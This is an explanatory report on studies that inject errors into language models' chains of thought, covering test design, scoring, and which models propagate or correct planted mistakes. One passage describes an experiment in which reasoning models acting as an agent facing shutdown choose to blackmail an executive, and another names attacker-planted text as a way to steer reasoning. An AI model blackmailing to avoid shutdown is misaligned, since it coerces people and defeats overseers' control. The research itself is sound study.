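# How errors injected into a chain of thought spread or get corrected

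## What happens after a wrong step

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before its final answer. The model takes this text as input while it writes more, so one wrong step can cause errors in everything after it. A wrong step can also do no harm, either because the model corrects it or because nothing later depends on it. To find out which happens, researchers use injection. They add their own text to the chain of thought or alter a step the model wrote, then let the model continue. The reasoning up to and including the altered step is the prefix, and what the model writes next is the continuation.

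### Why a written step matters later

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. To generate longer text, a program appends each predicted token to the input and runs the prediction again (University of Toronto lecture notes). Raschka notes in *autoregressive text generation* that this loop is strictly sequential, because token t+1 cannot be chosen before token t exists.

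Given a question q and the steps so far, r₁, …, rₖ, the model draws its next step from a probability distribution p(rₖ₊₁ | q, r₁, …, rₖ). If someone replaces the last step with a wrong one, r′ₖ, the model draws from p(rₖ₊₁ | q, r₁, …, r′ₖ) instead. Ordinary generation only adds text, so the wrong step stays in the context and the model can only correct it by writing more. But the context also contains the question and every earlier correct step, from which a model can often rederive the correct version of the altered step.

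How much the later text depends on the written steps varies with the problem. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the Transformer architecture, which nearly all leading language models use. A Transformer passes information upward through a fixed stack of layers for each token, so a late layer's results can reach an early layer only through a token that the model writes and then takes as input. The model must therefore use the chain of thought as working memory for a long enough series of dependent steps. A short calculation may fit inside a single pass through the layers, in which case the model may write the steps without needing them, and an error in them may change nothing.

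### Prompted models and reasoning models

At first, people got chains of thought by asking for them, typically with the phrase "Let's think step by step". Reasoning models write them because of their training. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) defines a reasoning model as one trained with reinforcement learning to produce long chains of thought, or trained to imitate such a model.

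*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, rewarding the accuracy and format of its output. As training went on, the responses grew longer and the model began to reconsider text it had already produced, often after writing "wait" or "alternatively". The rewards did not single out self-correction, which was presumably reinforced because it led to more right answers. R1-Zero's chains were hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company therefore began with thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned the model again on selected outputs and other data, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning.

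Models that are only prompted to repair errors do it poorly. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), four open-weight instruction-tuned model lines (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4) solved fewer than 40% of problems even when given the location of the error. Reasoning training helps, though unevenly. Von Recum and colleagues tested models on finding the first wrong step in a chain, including the "thinking" and ordinary "instruct" versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The thinking version found the step in 50.8% of word-sorting chains, compared with 2.8% for the instruct version. On multistep arithmetic they scored 76.4% and 76.0%, both far above the older GPT-4's 44.0%. So some of the improvement over early models has come from something other than training to reason at length.

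### Where wrong steps come from

The errors models make on their own seldom look like the ones experimenters plant. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) examined 74 chains in which GPT-4 had gone wrong on mathematical word problems without any planted error. Seven contained a calculation error that then spread, and six more showed an attempt to skip intermediate steps. Yee and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that their planted errors occur naturally. But spreading calculation errors appeared in fewer than one in ten of these failures, so results about altered sums may not apply to most of the mistakes models make by themselves.

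Other wrong steps arrive from outside. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, list the main routes:

- the output of a tool, such as a calculator or a search engine, that the model calls in mid-reasoning
- a passage from a retrieved document
- the notes of another AI agent working on part of the same task
- a person's edits to the reasoning
- text that an attacker has planted in order to steer the result

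In each case the model has to continue from a step it did not write, and Jia and Mu treat injection as a stand-in for all of them. It represents some cases better than others. Editing a step by hand is nearly the same as injecting one, but a tool's output is often labeled, which gives the model a reason to check it that it doesn't have when a step is silently altered.

### Three outcomes

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave language models school mathematics problems with partly finished solutions, some of which contained an error. In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, a friend gives him three times that number, and another friend then asks for half of what he has. The first friend gives him 14 × 3 = 42 buttons, so he has 42 + 14 = 56, and the correct answer is half of that, 28. When Aravindan and Kejriwal changed the 56 to 54, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered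 27.

The table shows that result alongside two other ways the solution could have continued. The first row follows GPT-4o-mini's working, and the other two are illustrations.

| Outcome | Continuation after "42 + 14 = 54" | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | Half of 54 is 27. Sam takes 27 buttons, so Mark keeps 27. | 27 |
| Explicit correction | Wait, 42 + 14 is 56, not 54. Half of 56 is 28, so Mark keeps 28. | 28 |
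| Silent recovery | Sam takes half of the 56 buttons, so Mark keeps 28. | 28 |

An error propagates when the continuation uses the wrong step and reaches a wrong final answer because of it. Here the cause is clear, since the answer of 27 is half of the altered sum, 54. An answer of 14 would also be wrong, but the altered sum would not explain it. Jia and Mu looked for this kind of trace in their own data and found that words and numbers that occurred only in the planted step appeared more often in continuations that ended in a wrong answer than in those that did not take up the error.

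An explicit correction states in writing that the step was wrong and repairs it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did this on another of Aravindan and Kejriwal's problems, where the altered solution gave a girl $89 instead of $33. It labeled the figure a typo and continued with $33. One continuation from Mistral Large on the same problem is harder to classify. It opens with a proposal to review the partial solution and correct any mistakes but never identifies one, so it does not count as an explicit correction under this definition.

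In a silent recovery, the final answer is right although the model never corrects the error in writing. The model may have redone the sum, it may have reached the answer in its layers without using the written sum, or the wrong step may never have mattered. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which traces the premises of every step in the chains of reasoning models, found that 79.6% of the errors had no connection to the final answer. About a third of the errors that did connect still led to a correct answer. The button problem requires the total, and 28 does not follow from the written sum of 54, so the model must have reached 28 some other way.

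It is hard to automate the sorting of explicit corrections from silent ones. Jia and Mu had a language model classify 15,336 continuations by Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small Google model, in which the error had not propagated. Across four wordings of the instructions, the share classed as silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. People were much more consistent. Two annotators, working separately on 500 continuations, agreed on 97.4% of them and never differed over whether the error had propagated. The distinction therefore seems sound, but a published split between explicit and silent corrections depends heavily on who or what did the sorting.

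Robustness, the usual summary measure, is the share of problems that a model still answers correctly after an injection, among those it solves without one. Both kinds of recovery count equally as successes.

### Two questions, and the studies that first asked them

Injecting an error can help show whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning and whether the model can repair damage to that reasoning. Suppose the answer to the button problem changes from 28 to 27. Then the written sum mattered, and the model failed to repair it. If the answer stays at 28, either the written sum did not matter or the model corrected it. An explicit correction shows that the model corrected it, since the model evidently used the altered text to write the correction, but if the model returns to 28 without mentioning the error, both explanations remain possible.

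Researchers first used injected errors to test whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic examined whether the chain is a true account of how a model reaches its answer or a justification for an answer already fixed. They used a dialogue model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. A second model rewrote one sentence of a chain to contain a mistake. The dialogue model then continued the chain from there and gave an answer, and the researchers counted how often it matched the original answer, whether or not that answer was correct. They estimated that the rewriting produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time, so some of the unchanged answers may have followed sentences with no real mistake.

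Lanham and colleagues give an example in which 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the right answer is 7.2%. When the 24% was changed to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues say the model chose the nearest option, but 7.2% is slightly nearer to 6%. Multiple-choice questions can hide the spread of an error in such cases, because a model that did choose the nearest option would have given the original answer, and the test would have counted the mistake as ignored even though the model had clearly used it.

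The results differed widely between tasks. For each task, Lanham and colleagues computed a score that is zero if the answer never changes, no matter where in the chain the mistake is, and rises as changes become more common. The score was 0.52 for algebra word problems and 0.07 for easy school science questions. The model's accuracy on the algebra problems was 28% without a chain of thought and 43% with one, while on the easy science questions it was 96% either way. That fits the working-memory account, in which written steps matter most where the model needs them. A set of logic questions fits that account badly. It had the second-highest score, 0.31, although writing out the reasoning raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, so written reasoning can evidently influence an answer without improving it.

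Yee and colleagues tested whether models recover from errors inserted into their own chains of thought. They took correct chains that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3 70B had written for four sets of mathematical word problems, changed one number in each, and had each model continue its own chain. They checked by hand that the answer depended on the altered number, so a correct answer meant the model had recovered from the error.

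Models recovered more often from obvious errors. On GSM8K, a widely used set of school math problems, GPT-4 recovered in 79% of cases when the number was too high by 1 and in 98% when it was too high by 101. Llama-3 recovered in 32% and 79% of cases, respectively. Recovery also depended on evidence elsewhere in the text. GPT-4 recovered from 95% of errors in copying a number that had already appeared correctly, from 79% of errors in a newly calculated number, and from only 26% when the wrong result appeared twice. In the last case, the preceding text contained no correct copy of the number, and the repetition made the wrong one seem more credible.

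Yee and colleagues also divided recoveries into "faithful" and "unfaithful", according to whether the text visibly supported the corrected value. With the small error on GSM8K, 51% of GPT-4's continuations were faithful recoveries. For Claude 3 Opus the figure was under 3%, even though it recovered in 68% of cases, so nearly all its recoveries had no visible support. Yee and colleagues counted a continuation as faithful even if it redid the sum without mentioning a mistake, which this report calls silent recovery. GPT-4 therefore explicitly corrected the error in at most 51% of its continuations.

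Both studies tested older models that wrote out their steps because they were prompted to. In 2026, von Recum and colleagues tested nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. These models recovered from most injections, so the 2024 recovery rates are a poor guide to such systems.

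## Designing an injection test

Injection tests follow a similar outline for any model. The researcher selects problems that the model solves unaided, divides its chain of thought into steps, alters one step at a chosen position, lets the model continue from there several times, and scores the answers. The choices made at each stage can change the result. The test that von Recum and colleagues ran on nine open-weight reasoning models is a useful example because they set explicit rules for most of these choices.

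### Choosing the problems

A wrong answer after an injection can be attributed to the injection only if the model could otherwise solve the problem. Von Recum and colleagues started from 150,581 competition problems and kept the 2,360 whose answers were plain numbers, which a program can check. They narrowed these to problems that DeepSeek-R1 had solved, had every model in the study attempt them, and selected 600 that all the models got right. They also allowed at most 20 problems with the same answer, so that a model could not do well by guessing common values.

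Testing all the models on the same problems makes their results comparable, but it also makes the test easy for the strongest ones. The smallest model had 1.5 billion parameters, so the 32-billion-parameter models were tested only on problems that a model about a twentieth of their size could solve. A large model may not need its written steps to solve such problems, and an error in those steps may have little effect on its answer for that reason alone.

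Jia and Mu instead filtered the problems separately for each model. For Gemma-2-9B-IT, the filter kept 86% of the GSM8K school math problems but only 58% of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. This leaves harder problems in the test, but two models are no longer tested on the same set. The filtered BIG-Bench Hard set also probably contains more problems that the model can barely solve.

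### Placing the error

Reasoning models usually leave a blank line between steps, so von Recum and colleagues split each chain there, into R₁, …, Rₙ. They defined the position of a step as the fraction of the chain's characters written by the end of it:

tᵢ = (|R₁| + … + |Rᵢ|) / (|R₁| + … + |Rₙ|)

Here |Rᵢ| is the length of step i in characters. The researchers set five targets, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and took the step that ended closest to each. Suppose a chain has four steps of 100, 250, 350 and 300 characters. The steps end at 0.10, 0.35, 0.70 and 1.00, so targets of 0.3 and 0.5 both select the second step, which can happen when a chain is short. After altering the step, the researchers deleted everything after it, because the rest of the chain would have given the model the correct working.

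The fraction describes how much text the model has written, which is not the same as how much of the problem remains. Jia and Mu injected errors a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and found that the number of remaining steps explained part of the effect of position. A late injection may even come after the model has worked out the answer. When Jia and Mu tested a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, they altered only the numbered solution that the model writes after its thinking. Their figures for that model therefore don't measure the effect of an error injected into the thinking itself.

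### The seven interventions

Von Recum and colleagues used seven kinds of injection, grouped by the harm they expected. A conventional model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, wrote the injections that had to fit the chain so far.

| Group | Intervention | What enters the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Continuation by another model | One correct step in another model's style |
| Benign | Paraphrase | A rewording of the whole chain up to that point |
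| Neutral | Random characters | Stray characters, until they make up a third of the step |
| Neutral | Wikipedia text | An unrelated paragraph in place of the step |
| Adversarial | Wrong continuation | A plausible but incorrect next step |
| Adversarial | Invented fact | A false mathematical statement that looks helpful |
| Adversarial | Unrelated chain of thought | The opening of a chain about another topic, in place of the step |

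Of the seven injections, only the wrong continuation and the invented fact give the model a false claim about the problem to build on. The other five test whether it can cope with a disruption or a change of style, so an average over all seven is weak evidence of whether errors spread.

A step written to be wrong may turn out to be right. One of the study's sample problems concerns a two-digit number. Putting a 5 in front of it gives a number 12 less than nine times the original. The "wrong" continuation printed for this problem gives the new number as 500 plus the original, and also as 12 less than nine times the original. Both statements are true (the number is 64, and 564 = 9 × 64 − 12). A model that carried on from this step would reach the correct answer without having recovered from an error, and the test would count that as a success. Lanham and colleagues had the same difficulty with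 some of their rewritten sentences.

Asking another language model to check the planted errors may not help much. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) changed one number in the middle of each of 720 correct solutions by two small Qwen3.5 models and left the final answer unchanged. Three other models judging the reasoning accepted 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered solutions, compared with 93%, 98% and 90% of the originals. It is safer to make the edit with a fixed rule and then confirm, by hand or with a calculator, that the result is false and that the answer depends on it.

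### Continuing and scoring

Von Recum and colleagues sampled eight continuations from each altered prefix. With 600 mathematics problems, seven interventions and five positions, that makes 168,000 continuations per model. This number overstates the independent evidence, because continuations of the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. Any margin of error should therefore be calculated over the 600 problems, not the individual continuations.

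Let K be the number of correct answers among the eight. The study scored each altered chain by three criteria:

- at-least-once robust if K ≥ 1
- majority robust if K ≥ 5
- all-robust if K = 8

A chain with five correct continuations out of eight therefore passes the first two criteria and fails the third. A chain with four out of eight also fails the majority criterion, because a tie is not a majority.

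The same model can look much more robust under one criterion than under another. If each of the eight continuations is independently correct with probability p, a chain is at-least-once robust with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸ and all-robust with probability p⁸. The probability that it is majority-robust is the binomial probability of five or more correct continuations.

| Chance that one continuation is correct | At least once | Majority | All eight |
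|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 36.3% | 0.4% |
| 70% | over 99.9% | 80.6% | 5.8% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 99.5% | 43.0% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 92.3% |

Von Recum and colleagues focus on majority robustness because an occasional unlucky sample does not affect it. That is a fair reason, but it also means that a model can get a near-perfect majority score even if one in ten of its continuations is wrong. Someone who runs a model once per question would learn more from the share of correct continuations, which can be calculated from the same data.

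The limit on output length should leave room for the model to notice the error and start again. Grading programs normally mark a continuation wrong if it reaches the limit before stating an answer, as Taşaltı and colleagues point out for ordinary solutions. Injections often make chains longer, sometimes several times longer, so a tight limit can make a slow recovery look like a failure.

### What to compare the result with

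A model that solved a problem once, and so passed the filter, may still fail on the next attempt even without an injected error. To account for this, a test can also let the model continue from the unaltered prefix, cut at the same point, and compare the two results. Aravindan and Kejriwal did this with 13 models on GSM8K. The small Ministral 3B answered 80% of problems correctly from clean partial solutions and 22% from versions with a wrong sum. Without the clean run, the error would seem to have caused the entire 78% failure rate, but it lowered accuracy by 58 percentage points. The same model's accuracy on clean partial solutions ranged from 78% to 99% across the sets prepared for different kinds of alteration, so each set needs its own baseline.

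None of the seven interventions used by von Recum and colleagues leaves the prefix untouched. The closest is a correct step written by another model, but it also changes the style.

A wrong step can also be compared with irrelevant text inserted in the same place, which interrupts the reasoning without supplying a wrong value. If the two prefixes are otherwise alike, any additional damage from the wrong step must come from its content. In the example of irrelevant text that Aravindan and Kejriwal print, the question is how old Rachel is. The altered version keeps the complete correct solution, including her age of 19, and scatters trivia through it, so a model can simply copy the answer. A chain that stops after a wrong sum contains no correct answer to copy, so the contrast between the two does not by itself show that models ignore irrelevant text more easily than errors.

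### Whose chain, and how the model resumes it

Von Recum and colleagues had each model continue its own chain. This is the closest match to a model that has just made a mistake, but it only works if the researcher can write into the model's reasoning. Aravindan and Kejriwal gave models the start of solutions supplied with GSM8K and asked for the rest, which allowed them to include closed models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Gemini 3 Flash corrected an error, it referred to a typo in "the partial solution", so it was evidently treating the text as something it had been given. This kind of test shows how a model handles someone else's work, such as a tool's output or another agent's notes. The results may not apply to a model's own reasoning, though when von Recum and colleagues swapped chains between three of their models, the outcome depended far more on which model continued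 the chain than on which had started it.

After a step is altered, the model can either continue directly from that step, which is called forced continuation, or receive the altered chain in a new turn with a request for the answer. Jia and Mu chose forced continuation because a new turn encourages the model to solve the problem again from the question, which would make it look more robust than it is. Forced continuation reduces that risk but does not remove it, since the question is still in the context unless the researcher hides it.

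A new turn can also make a model look less robust than it is. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave open-weight models a question together with a finished solution and asked for the answer. Corrupting the last third of GSM8K solutions lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 percentage points, but by only 4 points when Garcia first removed the closing line that stated the answer. The model was largely copying that line, since in a further test it was right 95% of the time when only the steps were wrong and 40% of the time when only the closing line was wrong. The copying weakened with model size, and Qwen2.5-32B followed the wrong line in only 1% of cases.

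Anyone who gives models finished chains should therefore vary the closing line separately from the steps, and plant errors at several positions instead of only near the end. Cutting the chain right after the altered step avoids most of the problem because it removes the closing line. But the planted step must not itself resemble a closing line. Some of Jia and Mu's injections on GSM8K confidently stated a wrong final answer, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct treated them as the end of the solution, writing nothing further in 97.7% of cases. Jia and Mu classed these as propagation but left them out of their headline figures, since a model that stops has deferred to the planted answer without reasoning from it.

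### Memorized answers and unnatural errors

GSM8K and other popular benchmarks are public, so a model may have seen the answers in training and be able to give them whatever the chain contains. Garcia recommends asking each question with no chain at all. If accuracy is about as high as it is with the chain, robustness on those questions is not evidence about the reasoning. This check also catches questions that the model can solve without writing out the steps, which are uninformative for the same reason. Taşaltı and colleagues reduced the risk of memorized answers by including problems from a Turkish mathematics olympiad held on 16 May 2026, after the release of every model they used. This protection does not last long, since they note that copies of problems from the American AIME competition appear in public datasets within days.

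A model may also reject a planted error because it looks out of place. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared inserting outside text with inserting text that the model could plausibly have written at that point. The experiments used four open-weight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, in a scenario where an AI agent facing shutdown can blackmail an executive. The inserted sentences expressed doubt, ethical concern and similar thoughts. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other chains hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Macar and colleagues also sampled many possible next sentences from the model itself and inserted those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail.

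Those were decisions rather than calculations, and the insertions were not errors, so the size of the difference may not transfer to mathematics. But the result is a reason to suspect that tests using text the model didn't write overstate robustness. A tester could use the same sampling method to get natural errors, by drawing many next steps from the model and keeping a wrong one. With a reliable model this would take many samples, because most would be right.

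Making the edit small takes less work. Taşaltı and colleagues changed numbers by one or two, swapped two digits or replaced a single digit, and never changed a number that appeared in the question or the final answer. One of Aravindan and Kejriwal's examples contains a much larger error, 9 × 4 = 15. Edits that look harmless also need testing. When Garcia replaced the closing line of each solution with a sentence proposing to verify the calculation, Qwen2.5-7B put a minus sign in front of 94 of 100 answers.

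### Labeling the outcomes

After collecting the continuations, the researcher has to sort them into propagation, explicit correction and silent recovery. Jia and Mu first used a keyword rule that counted words such as "wait" or "actually" as signs of explicit correction. The rule failed partly because some of the injected text contained those words. Jia and Mu then had a language model, Claude Haiku, classify the unclear cases using written definitions.

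These definitions largely determined the split between the two kinds of recovery. The main prompt told the judge to count a continuation as a correction if it used the right value without mentioning the error, which most readers would call a silent recovery. This is why the silent share ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across Jia and Mu's four versions of the prompt. The number of propagated errors stayed fixed only because they re-judged just the continuations in which the error had not propagated, so this comparison doesn't show whether the propagation count is sound.

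It comes from the two human annotators, who labeled their 500 continuations without seeing the existing labels, in a sample weighted toward the cases on which the four prompts disagreed. Jia and Mu then compared the annotators' consensus with their own labels:

| Comparison with the human consensus | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Existing labels, propagation or not | 96.2% |
| Existing labels, all three outcomes | 76.0% |
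| Strictest definition of correction, all three outcomes | 84.2% |
| Main judge prompt, all three outcomes | 63.0% |

The last two rows cover the 419 continuations judged under all four prompts. In most of the disagreements, the existing label was explicit correction and the annotators chose silent recovery, as they did for 86 of the 119 continuations labeled explicit corrections.

The annotators agreed perfectly with each other on propagation, but they had been told to mark every wrong final answer as propagation. They were therefore agreeing on which answers were wrong, which is easy to judge, and not on what had caused the errors. To attribute a wrong answer to the planted step, a researcher still needs the clean prefix for comparison or some trace of the planted value in the continuation.

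Automatic scoring can mark right answers as wrong. The annotators checked 35 BIG-Bench Hard continuations that the automatic rule had marked as propagation and found that 14 had reached the right answer. In most of these 14, the answer-extraction program had picked up a stray letter "A" from the text. The annotators found no such mistakes on GSM8K or on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

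The difference in correct answers between altered and clean prefixes is the measure to trust, once a check by hand has confirmed that the program extracts answers correctly. The share of explicit corrections is much weaker evidence, and comparing it between studies is riskier still. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, found the same weakness in a related task, judging whether a chain acknowledges a misleading hint that changed the model's answer. Three automatic methods applied to the same 10,276 chains from 12 open-weight models gave acknowledgment rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. The ranking of models also varied, with Qwen3.5-27B first by one method and seventh by another.

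## Which injected errors spread

Most reasoning models recover from a single wrong step on problems they can readily solve. Von Recum and colleagues found this for most of the nine open-weight models they tested in mathematics, science and logic. In another experiment, however, which included some of the same models, injected text cut a model's accuracy by as much as 92%. Whether an error spreads depends on the model, the difficulty of the problem, and the kind of error and its position. Published tests combine these factors in very different ways.

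### Which model continues the chain

In von Recum and colleagues' main test, majority robustness was close to 100% for almost every pairing of model and injection. The smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, did worst with every injection. Among the largest models, EXAONE-Deep-32B did noticeably worse when the injected text was the opening of an unrelated chain of thought, and QwQ-32B did noticeably worse when it was a passage of irrelevant text.

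In a further experiment on 326 logic problems, the researchers inserted a wrong step about 30% of the way through the chain, let the model write one paragraph, inserted another wrong step, and so on, up to five times. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

| Model | One wrong step | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4% | 48.4% | 45.6% |
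| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.2% | 89.4% | 84.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.0% | 91.5% | 88.1% |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 96.8% | 92.1% | 91.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 98.4% | 94.3% | 93.4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 95.9% | 97.6% | 98.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.9% | 96.9% | 94.7% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.8% | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.1% |

Phi-4-reasoning-plus did better after five errors than after one, so gaps of two or three points here may be chance. Larger gaps are less likely to be chance. After five errors, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was wrong about six times as often as the other two models of its size, EXAONE-Deep and QwQ. DeepSeek trained it to imitate R1's chains, while the other two learned through reinforcement learning. Three models are too few to attribute the difference to the training method, but they do show that size alone doesn't determine how well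 a model recovers from injected errors.

For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the second error lowered the score by 11 points, and the next three together lowered it by only about 6 more. After two errors, most of the continuations that still succeeded were probably for problems that the model could solve almost regardless of what its chain contained. There is no error-free run to compare with the model's score after one error, so some of the 36.6% of continuations that failed might have failed anyway.

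Von Recum and colleagues also had one model start a chain and another finish it, with an injection 30% of the way through. These are the majority robustness scores:

| Model that finished the chain | Started by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Started by R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Started by QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 65.3% | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 90.8% | 94.0% | 93.8% |
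| QwQ-32B | 97.1% | 98.4% | 99.3% |

The score depended mainly on which model took over. It was about 98% with QwQ-32B and about 67% with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and changing the starting model never moved it by more than 3.2 points. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) reports a related failure, in which models given correct reasoning by another model often rejected it and followed a wrong path. Qwen3-1.7B gained no more from Qwen3-235B's reasoning than from other models' reasoning.

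Aravindan and Kejriwal tested a wider range of models, including several closed ones. They used 100 GSM8K problems for each kind of alteration to the supplied solutions. The last column covers solutions that give a result in a different unit, such as seconds instead of minutes.

| Model | Correct from a clean start | Correct after a wrong sum | Change in points | Change after a unit conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
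| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% | −58 | −33 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% | −56 | −11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% | −35 | −7 |
| Ministral 8B | 98% | 69% | −29 | −6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 73% | −25 | −20 |
| Mistral Large | 97% | 89% | −8 | −1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% | −7 | −8 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 98% | 92% | −6 | −6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99% | 94% | −5 | −5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 95% | −4 | −3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 99% | 96% | −3 | −7 |
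| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% | +1 | −2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 98% | +1 | −3 |

From smallest to largest, the three Mistral models lost 58, 29 and 8 points, about as clear a size effect as 100 problems can show. The stronger models differ by only a few problems, so their order means little. Aravindan and Kejriwal fitted a line through all 13 models and found that robustness to a wrong sum rose by 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1, for each tenfold increase in parameters. But they had to guess the sizes of the closed models, and several models are already at the top of the scale, so the slope only roughly describes the smaller ones.

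### The cost in extra text

A model may write much more after an injection even if it still reaches the right answer. Von Recum and colleagues compared the length of each continued chain, excluding the injected text, with that of the model's original. Phi-4-reasoning-plus distorts their averages because its chains grew by at least 390% after six of the seven injections and by 331% after the paraphrase. They grew by 404% after a correct step and 390% after a wrong one, so repairing an error can't explain the extra text. Something about resuming mid-chain may have caused it. The right-hand column gives the averages without this model.

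| Injection | Average change in length, nine models | Without Phi-4-reasoning-plus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step by another model | +50% | +6% |
| Paraphrase | +28% | −10% |
| Random characters | +86% | +34% |
| Wikipedia text | +229% | +180% |
| Wrong continuation | +58% | +16% |
| Invented fact | +64% | +23% |
| Unrelated chain of thought | +96% | +53% |

For the other eight models, a wrong step makes a chain about 16% longer, while a correct step in an unfamiliar style makes it 6% longer. Only the ten-percentage-point difference is due to the error. QwQ-32B, which almost always recovered, wrote 16% more, and EXAONE-Deep-32B wrote 9% more.

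Irrelevant text lengthened the chains far more than false text did. Much of the increase from Wikipedia text comes from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose chains grew by 665%, but even QwQ-32B's chains grew by 167%. Paraphrases shortened most models' chains, apparently because paraphrasing removed expressions of doubt.

Later errors seem to do more harm. The nine-model average for a wrong step rose from 41% when the step was injected a tenth of the way through the chain to 68% when it was injected nine tenths of the way through. That average includes Phi-4-reasoning-plus, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

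### Harder problems

An error is more likely to spread when the problem is hard for the model. Jia and Mu measured how often errors spread on three sets of questions, keeping only questions the model had answered correctly without an injection. The table gives the share of continuations in which the error spread, with the model's unaided accuracy on the full set in brackets.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
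|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

In both Gemma and Llama, injected errors spread more as accuracy falls. Llama is the less accurate of the two, and errors spread more in it on every set. This fits the working-memory account, since a model that relies on its written steps has to build on any errors in them.

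The reasoning model is an exception to this pattern, because errors seldom spread even though its accuracy was low. Jia and Mu attribute this to its training, but they altered only the solution that follows the thinking. If the finished thinking stayed in the context, the model had a correct version to copy from. After discarding the reasoning model's shorter solutions, they also had only 1,603 continuations for it, compared with 21,238 for Gemma.

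Jia and Mu point out a flaw in their comparison across question sets. They had changed numbers and arithmetic operations on GSM8K but inserted false statements in words on the other two sets, so the kind of error could explain the differences as well as difficulty could. They therefore tried both kinds of error on easy and hard arithmetic, again with Gemma. The hard problems were the multistep arithmetic questions in BIG-Bench Hard.

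| Kind of error | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed numbers or operations | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statements in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Changed numbers spread 16 times as often on the hard problems, and false statements about three times as often. In Llama, changed numbers also spread more often on the hard problems, about 78% of the time compared with about 12%. So the kind of error alone does not explain the difference between question sets.

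Jia and Mu fitted a statistical model to 28,584 continuations and attribute 98.8% of the variation it explains to difficulty and only 0.8% to the kind of error. This split understates the effect of the kind of error. On multistep arithmetic, changed numbers spread 46 percentage points more often than false statements did. The statistical model treats multistep arithmetic as a difficulty level of its own, above the rest of BIG-Bench Hard, yet false statements spread less often there (18.6%) than across BIG-Bench Hard as a whole (40.9%). The high rate at that top level comes from the changed numbers, but the analysis counts most of it as an effect of difficulty.

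Comparing subjects within MMLU gives better evidence, because the answer format and the five kinds of injected false statement were the same throughout and so can't explain the differences. Across 29 subjects, Gemma's propagation rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology, where its unaided accuracy was 93%, to 53.7% in global facts. Some of this variation may reflect how often each subject's facts appear in training data.

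The BIG-Bench Hard rates are probably too high. Jia and Mu's two annotators labeled a random sample and found that errors had propagated in 24% of BIG-Bench Hard continuations, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. They found propagation in 15% of MMLU continuations and in none from GSM8K. BIG-Bench Hard still has the highest rate and GSM8K the lowest, but the gap between BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU is smaller than under the automatic labels.

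### Kinds of error

Changed numbers do the most damage in tasks that require calculating with them. On two other BIG-Bench Hard tasks, logical expressions and counting objects, Gemma followed changed numbers less often than false statements (19% against 23%, and 16% against 24%). Jia and Mu suggest that such changes are irrelevant to these tasks, so the model ignores them.

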